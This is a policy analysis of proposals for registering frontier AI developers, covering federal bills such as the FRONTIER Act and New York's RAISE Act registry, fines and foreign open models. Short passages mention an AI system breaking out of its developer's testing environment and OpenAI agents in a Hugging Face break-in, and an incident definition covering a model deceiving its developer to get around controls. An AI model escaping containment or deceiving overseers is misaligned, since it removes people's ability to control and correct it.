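### Government contracts and access to the courts

The federal government could also refuse to buy unregistered models, even if private businesses remained free to use them. It already makes most of its contractors use E-Verify. Companies must also generally register in a central database, the System for Award Management, before they can win a federal contract.

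In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to obtain documents such as model descriptions and acceptable-use policies from suppliers of large language models, as part of a campaign against ideological bias in AI. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. They could easily ask for a registry identifier too. But a developer with no government customers could ignore the requirement, and officials would need to check models that contractors had built into other products.

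Legislators could also bar unregistered developers from suing. In most American states, a company from another state that does business without registering locally cannot sue in the state's courts until it registers. If the same rule applied to AI models, a customer could refuse to pay for an unregistered model, and the developer could not sue for the money until it had registered.

California treats unlicensed building contractors more harshly. They cannot sue for payment, and customers can reclaim what they have paid. A refund rule would worry an AI developer with large corporate contracts, but it would also let a customer use a model for a year and then recover the whole price because of a clerical mistake. The milder rule suits a simple duty to file better. Neither rule would much threaten a developer whose customers pay monthly in advance, because such a developer rarely has to sue.

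### How large the fines should be

McKernon and colleagues would fine developers a percentage of annual turnover or a fixed amount for each day they failed to register. A fixed fine that would ruin a university team might mean nothing to a large company. They give these examples from other industries:

| Company | What it did | Amount | Share of annual turnover, by their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
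| Pfizer | Promoted drugs for unapproved uses | $2.3 billion | 4.6% |
| Meta | Broke European rules on data transfers | €1.2 billion | About 2% |
| Volkswagen | Cheated on emissions tests | $4.3 billion | About 1.9% |

Meta's fine was nearer 1 per cent of the whole group's revenue, so a registry law would need to specify whether fines are based on the revenue of the group or of one subsidiary. None of these companies was fined only for filing a form late, so the examples are a better guide to the maximum fine for serious deception than to the usual fine for a missed deadline.

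A fine set as a percentage of turnover can also be too small. At 2 per cent, a company with a turnover of $20 billion would pay $400 million, while a start-up that had spent $70 million on a training run but earned only $5 million would pay $100,000. The European Union avoids this by setting its maximum fine at a percentage of turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher. New York's law uses fixed amounts.

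Even a very large fine might not deter a developer with something to hide. Suppose an honest filing would reveal a dangerous ability and delay a release, at a cost of $500 million. With a $400 million fine and a one in five chance of being caught, the developer's expected loss from lying would be only $80 million. The risk of also losing business customers might deter it, as might better inspections. The Bank of Boston case suggests that a fairly small fine can change an industry's behaviour once companies believe that officials will enforce the rules.

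### Foreign open-weight models

A Chinese company with no American office could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, publish the weights for free download and never register in the United States. American officials would struggle to collect a fine, and the company would have no American sales to lose.

The ban would mainly affect Americans. Under the 2023 proposal, a bank that ran the model on its own computers would break the law, as would a cloud company that offered it to customers. Under the 2024 proposal, businesses would have to check whether the model was registered and would find that it was not. Officials could probably make large companies comply, but they would rarely detect someone running the model at home. The ban would not affect users abroad, and a fine for using an unregistered model would do little to deter a criminal planning a cyberattack.

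In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If an American company registered a new closed model in January, anyone might be able to download a model of similar general ability in May. Officials could still suspend the American model, but by then suspending it would do little to keep its abilities from people who would misuse them. The lag is an average, however, and open models may take longer to match a particular dangerous ability.

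Many foreign open models may not have to register. Some, like DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, are far below the 2024 design's main threshold, so only its clause for high-risk fields could cover them.

McKernon and colleagues suggest that open models may eventually have to meet stricter safety requirements before release, but a foreign developer that ignores the registry could ignore those requirements too. Export controls also help little, because they mainly restrict what leaves the United States. The November 2026 rule also removed a control on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

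A better answer would be for American law to require the first company that offers a foreign model commercially to register it, much as European chemical law requires importers to register substances from abroad. The company could report the number of parameters, the licence and the results of its own tests. It would usually have to estimate the training compute, and might know very little about the training data.

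Officials could also create the entry themselves. Unlike a closed model, an open-weight model can be downloaded and tested without the developer's help. An entry by CAISI would give businesses an identifier to check and let them keep using the model legally unless officials found a reason to object. Officials would still know little about how the developer had trained the model, but they would not learn more by banning its use.

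## What Congress took from the registry proposals

Only Congress could create a permanent registry with a ban on unregistered models. Between September 2023 and October 2026, members put forward seven notable frameworks, drafts and bills on powerful AI models, and Anthropic circulated an eighth. These texts differ on whether a developer must register, which developers are covered, who receives the filing, and whether the developer then has to wait for approval.

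### Registration as part of a licence

In May 2023 Altman suggested to a Senate subcommittee that AI models be licensed. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, announced a framework for AI legislation on 8 September, eight weeks after the Carnegie essay. The version from Blumenthal's office would require companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. They would also have to register information about the models.

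Like Hadfield's plan, the framework would have companies register. Hadfield's plan would let a company go ahead once it had filed its details, but the framework makes registration part of a licence. To qualify, a company would have to manage risks, test models before release, control the quality of its data and report incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants. The clause on high-risk uses would also cover a small seller of facial recognition software, which a threshold set near GPT-4 would exempt.

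Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). In 2025, he and Hawley introduced a bill on frontier models that centered on government testing.

### Notice and testing before release

In December 2024, the senators who had proposed licences in the Romney framework introduced a milder bill. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The bill covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and that people in the United States can use, if they are general-purpose or specialise in fields such as biology or hacking.

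A developer would run a standard evaluation instead of registering. It would send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department and give written notice that it wanted to release the model. The office could then begin a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. The office could prohibit the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or hacking risks. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

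The bill did not expressly require developers to wait during the review. It banned the release of models that the office had already prohibited, and left timelines to later regulations. Without such regulations, a developer might have released a model the day after giving notice, while officials were still deciding whether to review it.

The bill would have created something close to a register of data centres by requiring owners to report the location of any facility that could perform 10^20 operations a second. McKernon and colleagues had left locations out of their registry design three months earlier because a leaked list might help saboteurs. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

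Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing large AI models. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the threshold at 10^26 operations and the fine for noncompliance at $1 million or more a day. The bill text on congress.wiki counts open-source release as deployment, so Meta would have to submit a qualifying model before publishing its weights.

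Under this bill, officials would learn about a model by testing it. That avoids the problem of false or vague filings, but officials would have no way to find a developer that failed to come forward.

### The registration duty in the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft would require frontier developers with group revenue above $50 million to publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. These developers would also have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire a private, CAISI-licensed auditor.

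The *Section-by-Section Summary* of this draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a pilot programme in which NIST would create a template for documenting AI models, with fields for the developer's identity, the model's name, its release date and the cutoff date of its training data. The template could serve as the start of a registry form, but the summary lists no registry or duty to register.

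Another clause in the draft would have made it harder for officials to follow Hadfield's plan of collecting facts first and writing rules later. When companies shared information with CAISI as part of its general work on testing and standards, the clause would have barred any government from using that information to regulate the activity it described. OpenAI had asked BIS for a similar limit in 2024.

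Seven weeks after releasing the draft, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill that does require registration. Section 4(k) of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, would bar a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. Developers would file the statement with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and pay a fee to cover the scheme's running costs. The requirement would take effect a year after the bill became law or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large frontier developer, whichever was later.

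The company would give its names, its addresses and three points of contact. A privately held company would also name everyone who owned 5 per cent or more of it, or had in the past five years. A listed company would name only owners of 50 per cent or more. Companies would renew the statement every year, or sooner if the information changed materially or a frontier model changed ownership. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed.

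Section 4(k) does not require an official to approve the statement, so this is registration in the strict sense. It also applies at an earlier stage than the 2024 design, because a company needs a statement on file to develop a model as well as to release one.

#### Which developers the bill would miss

To qualify as a large frontier developer, a developer must have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates must also have together spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had revenue above $50 million.

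Under the revenue test, a new laboratory that spent $2 billion in a year on training a frontier model but sold nothing would not have to register, although it would qualify under the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. The bill would still require it to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and to publish a report if it released the model, so officials might first learn of the laboratory from an incident report.

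The Under Secretary could not close this gap, because the bill lets the office raise the thresholds but not lower them, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. Only Congress could lower the compute threshold as training methods improved. A large company would at least stay on the register after one qualifying training run, even if its later models used less compute.

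#### Penalties and staff

A company that failed to file would face a fine of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is less than 0.4 per cent of the $1 billion a company must have spent to qualify. The general penalty for breaking other duties in the same section is up to $1 million a day, and the bill is unclear on whether an unregistered company could also face that penalty. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which would probably worry a large developer more than the daily fine.

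Unlike Hadfield's plan, section 4(k) puts no duty on customers. A bank could buy from an unregistered developer without breaking it.

The FRONTIER Act is also vague about the office that would keep the register. The 2024 Senate bill authorised $50 million for its new office, and the June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years. The sponsors' summary of the Act includes no budget for the Under Secretary. Fees would pay for registration, but the same official would also have to write rules, read incident reports and license auditors.

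### Powers to block a model

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that it would give AI developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by 14 September and were still arguing about who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

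No registry appears in the accounts of this draft. A duty of care could apply without one, since a court could judge a developer's conduct after an accident. But officials who want to block a release need to know about it beforehand.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, unveiled on 23 September. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Officials would learn about models before development began, but through licensing rather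 than a registry.

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own draft bill. *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes a bill that would require companies to test the most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. The government could block a model only if a judge agreed, and only to prevent an imminent catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the same two figures to define catastrophic risk, but under that bill the commerce secretary could issue an order first and the company could contest it afterwards.

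### Whether lawmakers passed over a registry

The table compares the eight texts. For the Senate negotiators' draft and Anthropic's, it relies on press reports.

| Text | Must developers register? | Who is covered | Which body | Does approval follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | Yes, with information about their models | Developers of advanced general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses | New independent body | Yes, a licence |
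| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | No, but they must give notice before release | Developers of certain models above 10^26 operations | New office in Commerce | No, but the office may prohibit release |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | No, they submit models for testing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Energy | Testing must come before release |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | No | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million, with more duties above $500 million | CAISI | No |
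| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Yes, as companies | Frontier developers above set levels of spending and revenue | New under secretary in Commerce | No, but the commerce secretary may suspend a model in an emergency |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | None reported | Developers of the most advanced models | Under negotiation | No, but the government may block some releases |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | No, but they must submit development plans | Developers of advanced AI | New Department of AI | Yes |
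| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | None reported | Developers of the most powerful models | Not reported | No, but the government may block a model if a judge agrees |

The table suggests that lawmakers preferred public reports, audits or approval before release to a bare registry. None of the eight texts adopts the 2023 proposal by Hadfield and colleagues, which would require developers only to register. All but the June draft would let officials stop or delay a release in some way.

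The Blumenthal-Hawley framework included registration, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors added it between June and July 2026, so lawmakers did not reject the idea. The texts alone do not show whether members considered a registry on its own and turned it down.

The FRONTIER Act adopts the duty to register found in the registry proposals but leaves out most of the information a registry would hold. The 2024 design lists twelve kinds of information for developers to provide, from their contact details to their plans for monitoring a model after release. The Act's disclosure statement covers only the contact details. Developers would disclose some of the rest under the bill's other requirements. Their public report on each new model would include the release date, the intended uses and the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and their published framework would describe how they protect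 model weights.

Neither the statement nor the public report has to include the model's size, training compute, architecture or training data. Compute is a surprising omission, because the bill uses it to decide which models count as frontier models. Suppose a registered company releases a model and says that it took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. The company would not have to publish a report on it, and officials would have no figure in the register to compare with the company's claim. An auditor might find the true figure, but the annual audit checks whether the company has followed its own framework.

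The FRONTIER Act would give officials more information about internal use than the 2024 design by McKernon and colleagues. Every three months, large developers would normally have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they were using internally. The 2024 design would have required no filing about those models before the public got access.

### What came from the scholars

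The text of a bill rarely shows where its drafters got an idea. The timing of the Blumenthal-Hawley framework fits the Carnegie essay, but it fits the May hearing at least as well. Both senators led the subcommittee that heard Altman propose licences, and their framework also proposed licensing.

The House heard similar testimony. In June 2023 the executive director of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, told the House Science Committee that a new organisation might be needed "to license AI software", according to CSET's comments on the framework. Congress had therefore heard the idea of a licensing body before the senators wrote their framework, though they did not necessarily get it from CSET. The testimony was about licences, so it is little evidence of support for a registry.

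The FRONTIER Act's registration duty has a closer match in state law. A bill on the New York State Senate website has a section headed "Large frontier developer disclosure", and the federal bill requires a disclosure statement from large frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names New York's law, so the federal sponsors knew about it. The similar wording makes New York a plausible source but doesn't prove that the sponsors borrowed from it.

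Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for improvements between the June draft and the July bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He did not name them or say what they changed.

The bill most closely resembles Hadfield's work in its rules on independent verification. She and Jack Clark had proposed that government set the required outcomes and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months must hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The government sets the standard that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks. Each organisation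 proposes its own tests and methods, and generally loses its licence if models it has verified fail to meet the standard.

Hadfield had proposed the same threat in answer to the worry about lenient regulators. The bill adds rules on the organisations' conflicts of interest and sources of funding. It also spares an organisation that found the problem and recommended an adequate fix, if the developer ignored the recommendation. Under the bill, as under her plan, officials might not notice an inadequate test in time.

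Hadfield endorsed a bill with licensed private testers in June 2026. Obernolte and Trahan had already released their draft by then, so her endorsement doesn't show that she inspired the approach.

Other bills overlap with parts of the debate. Ted Lieu, who in 2023 was open to registration but unsure what it would add, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Republican Nathaniel Moran in July 2026. It would require developers to maintain a way to shut their systems down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Hadfield's off-switch would instead work through the register. WLRN also describes the planned Stop Rogue AI Act, under which NIST would write guidelines for tracking AI agents and verifying who built them. This is close to Hadfield's idea of registering agents, but without an official register.

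The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) resembles the first recommendation of Guha and colleagues. It would require developers to report certain kinds of activity involving their models within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that it had occurred.

### Reasons for and against a federal duty

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act argued mostly for oversight in general and said little about the register itself. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and said such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and said the bill was imperfect but could pass. Republican Scott Franklin stressed that the bill covered only a handful of companies and would not affect start-ups.

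Houchin's example supports the bill's incident reports more than its register. Officials would learn about a breakout from a report, and would need the register mainly to contact a company that had not reported one.

The House Democratic commission on AI thought the earlier draft too weak, complaining that it did not "meet the enormity" of the issue, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Industry critics found it too intrusive. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft's audits and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets at risk, as *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports. A register of names, owners and contacts would reveal very little that a company could call a trade secret, though private companies might object to listing their former investors.

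OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's independent audits but did not endorse the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had never before backed a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work. On 9 September, OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules.

President Trump was much less receptive. When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development that month, he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

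#### One national rule in place of state laws

The sponsors wanted a single federal standard so that companies would not have to follow a different law in each state. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists this among the main reasons they gave for the June draft. For three years, that draft would have overridden any state or local law aimed specifically at the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people used AI.

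The July bill is narrower. According to its sponsors' summary, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits and verification, and incident reporting. The summary names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. It also lists areas that states could still regulate, including child protection and their own purchases of AI. State attorneys general could choose to receive confidential reports sent to the Under Secretary and could sue developers that broke the federal rules.

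The summary does not list registration as a separate area, so New York might argue that it could keep its register. A developer would probably reply that making companies identify themselves is a form of transparency. Congress could avoid a lawsuit over this by adding a sentence about state registers.

Supporters of registration would find overriding state laws worthwhile if federal officials received at least as much information as the states had collected. A federal list of company names would be a poor replacement for a more detailed state register. But a single federal filing requirement would save companies from repeating the same facts in several states, and would cover developers that avoided states with demanding laws.

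In June, Anthropic wrote that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law". Its October draft would override certain state laws, including some in California. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. If he is right, states might lose their powers in exchange for a federal law weaker than the House bill.

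### The end of the congressional session

The House referred H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect the June draft to get out of committee either, because some companies and members of Congress opposed it.

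In the Senate, Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess to focus on child safety, then said in September that he might hold one. AFP reported on 16 October that Congress had not passed a federal AI law and would not meet again until after the 3 November elections.

That left about two months for any of the bills to pass. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not become law by then lapse. A member of the new House would then have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act, and the committees would start over. The sponsors could then add training compute to the disclosure statement and remove the revenue test for laboratories that spend billions before they sell anything.

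## New York's registry of frontier AI developers

New York has already enacted a registration duty very similar to the one in the FRONTIER Act, which Congress may never pass. The New York duty takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of running the scheme. Developers file the statements with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026.

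### How registration entered the bill

The RAISE Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, did not include a registry when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* lists the bill's section on violations directly after the one on transparency requirements. The bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. It would have required them to hire an independent auditor every year and let state officials see their full safety protocols.

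Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The deal included a new state office, and Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, a law firm's account of the signing, already lists registering developers and charging them fees among the office's duties. The registration requirement therefore seems to have come from the governor's negotiations with legislators. The amendment containing it reached the legislature on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Mondaq.

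Nothing in this sequence shows that the sponsors drew on Hadfield, Cuéllar or McKernon. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), led with safety protocols for severe risks. Financial regulation is a more likely model for the register. The Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, charges them for it, and looks closely at who owns them. AI developers face much the same requirements under the registration section.

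### Who has to file

The New York State Senate's amendment, *S. 8828*, counts any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. It defines a company as a frontier developer as soon as the company starts training a model covered by that threshold. Only large frontier developers, whose group's revenue also passed $500 million in the previous calendar year, must register.

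The developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power, so the law does not cover a student who spends $100 adjusting one of Meta's models. The law applies to developers based outside New York if their models operate in the state, but it exempts accredited New York universities for academic research.

The amendment added registration but also narrowed the group of companies that would have to register. The June 2025 bill would have covered a laboratory that spent heavily on frontier models and offered them to New Yorkers, even if it had earned nothing. The amended law has a gap like the FRONTIER Act's, in that such a laboratory does not have to register until its revenue passes $500 million. Until then, it must still report serious incidents and publish a short report on each model it releases, but it would not face the million-dollar fines for failing to do so,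 because those apply only to large frontier developers.

The June bill also covered a model if its developer had spent at least $5 million distilling it from a larger one. The amendment removed this provision. A company that trains a large model and then distils it still has to register because of the large model, but a company that only distils other companies' models may never have to.

There is also no grace period. If a company with a qualifying model earns $450 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, and from that day it may not operate the model in New York without a statement on file. The FRONTIER Act would give such a company 90 days.

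### What the statement contains

The list in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) is short. A developer must give:

- its name and every name it does business under
- the addresses of its principal place of business and of each office in New York
- its owners, with the same 5 and 50 per cent cut-offs for private and listed companies as in the FRONTIER Act
- three points of contact, the first of whom answers officials' questions

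The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or any reported fact changes materially. New models are not among the reported facts, so a company could register in December 2026, release three new frontier models in 2027, and not have to file again until the end of 2028. The statements identify the owners of each private company but might not name any models.

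DIGIT can ask for more information, however. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and a separate section lets DIGIT consider extra reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. DIGIT could try to use regulation to make developers report their training compute or list their models. A developer might sue, arguing that the legislature deliberately limited what developers must report, but the wording favours DIGIT.

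### What else developers report

New York collects most of its information about models through four other documents.

| Document | Who supplies it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | By 1 January 2027, then at least every two years | DIGIT, which publishes a list of filers |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed yearly, with material changes published within 30 days | Anyone |
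| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Anyone |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule | DIGIT, and agencies it shares with |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | DIGIT, and agencies it shares with |

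The transparency report covers a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The report does not cover the model's size, compute or training data. In the framework, a developer describes how it protects unreleased weights and how it decides that a model is dangerous. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from both documents if they explain why and keep the full text for five years.

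The summaries of internal use are the most valuable filings for a registry because they cover models that nobody outside the company can buy. According to the National Law Review, the department's guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, so a summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April. But the company summarises its own assessments, and the law does not prescribe any particular test.

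#### Which incidents count

The 72 hours begin when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents to DIGIT, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

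These deadlines apply to a narrow set of incidents. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but New York's threshold for a catastrophe is as high as the FRONTIER Act's. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would apparently not have to tell DIGIT.

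The July break-in at Hugging Face would be a borderline case. No account mentions injuries, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met the remaining part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing its agents for hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But its lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived the company and how much the risk had increased. The June 2025 bill's looser definition included events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

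### New York's register beside the 2024 design

McKernon and colleagues wanted a national registry of models, and New York has built a state register of companies. The table compares them.

| | New York's law | 2024 design |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Company | Model, or family of models |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in group revenue | Any of four tests, chiefly 10^26 operations, whatever the revenue |
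| Timing | From the start of training | Before the public gets access |
| Content | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | Twelve kinds of information, mostly about the model |
| Updates | Every two years, or after a material change | Twice a year |
| Confidentiality | List of filers public, contacts withheld | Public can check only whether a model is registered |
| Duty on users | None | Businesses must check that models are registered |
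| Fines | $1,000 a day for not filing, and up to $1 million, then $3 million, for other breaches | A share of turnover, or a daily amount |

New York's registry improves on the timing of the 2024 design, which would make officials wait for a model's release. In New York, a large developer must be registered while it trains a model and must report on internal use every quarter. OpenAI must also register if any of its models crossed the threshold, whether or not GPT-5 did.

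The 2024 design covers far more information than the New York statement, which corresponds roughly to the first of the design's twelve rows. New York is stricter only on ownership, since McKernon and colleagues treated foreign ownership as optional.

The two schemes also keep different things secret. McKernon and colleagues would seal nearly everything in the register. New York exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its freedom of information law, but that exemption does not cover disclosure statements. If a journalist asked DIGIT for the list of a private company's owners, the state would need some other ground to refuse.

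The lack of a duty on users matters most for enforcement, because customers have no legal reason to check DIGIT's list. The law also gives DIGIT no power to remove a developer from the register for a deceptive filing. New York's register therefore has no equivalent of Hadfield's off-switch. It is also less like a licence than either national proposal, because a developer that files and pays needs no approval.

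### What happens to a company that does not register

DIGIT can impose a civil penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected, after giving it notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, or about 0.07 per cent of the $500 million in revenue a company must exceed to be covered. The company would also owe an amount equal to its unpaid share of the scheme's costs.

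That share may be larger than the penalty. Finance.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reports that New York's budget includes $10.4 million to implement the law. If DIGIT split a similar sum equally among five companies each year, each would pay about $2.1 million annually. The law requires developers to pay pro rata but does not specify how to calculate their shares.

The attorney general can ask a court for larger fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue floor of $500 million, these are 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of annual revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the first fine is 0.005 per cent. The fines that McKernon and colleagues cited as examples ranged from about 1.9 to 4.6 per cent, or $9.5 million to $23 million for a company at the floor.

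It is unclear whether the attorney general could seek $1 million from a company just for not registering. She can penalize a large frontier developer that fails to "transmit a compliant document" required by the law, and a disclosure statement is arguably such a document. But EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) attributes the disclosure penalties to DIGIT. When the portal opened, a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would pursue companies that failed to register, according to The Paypers.

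The law also has a drafting flaw. The daily penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a filing, but the law never defines that term. A court would probably read it as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, though a company contesting the penalty could make the state argue for that reading.

I doubt that developers will register because of the fines. A well-known company would gain very little by refusing to file its name and address, and it would be openly breaking the law in a state where it has many customers. New York's attorney general can also use an older statute to ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly acting illegally, and such an order could cost a developer much more than $1,000 a day.

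### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no registry. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as New York's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. California also protects whistleblowers, whereas New York's legislators removed similar protections from their bill before passing it.

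Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes it as similar to California's law but with independent safety audits added, and does not mention a registry.

Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 registry essay, also helped to shape California's policy. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Cuéllar led the group with the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes. In their June 2025 report, they argued for public transparency, outside assessment of risks, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. They did not include a registry among their main recommendations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* quotes the report's statement that "transparency and independent risk assessment are essential", and points out that neither California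 nor New York ended up requiring the audits the report recommended.

This does not show that Cuéllar had changed his mind, since he was one of three leaders and the group was advising a single state. But California's law helps show how much New York's register adds. Officials in both states receive incident reports and summaries of internal use, and a developer has to identify itself when it files either one. The register's added benefits are real but small. New York gains a list of owners, a way to pay for its office, and a fixed date after which an unregistered company is in breach.

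### Objections and the first months

Industry mostly objected to the original bill and to having different rules in different states. The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the rewritten law as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" because it followed California's. Mondaq's summary of the final text instead calls it another unique state standard, largely because of the 72-hour deadline.

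The federal government may object more forcefully. Eight days before Hochul signed the bill, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". The registration section would be hard to challenge on those grounds, since giving an address takes a company little effort. The framework and the risk summaries would be easier to challenge, particularly as compelled speech.

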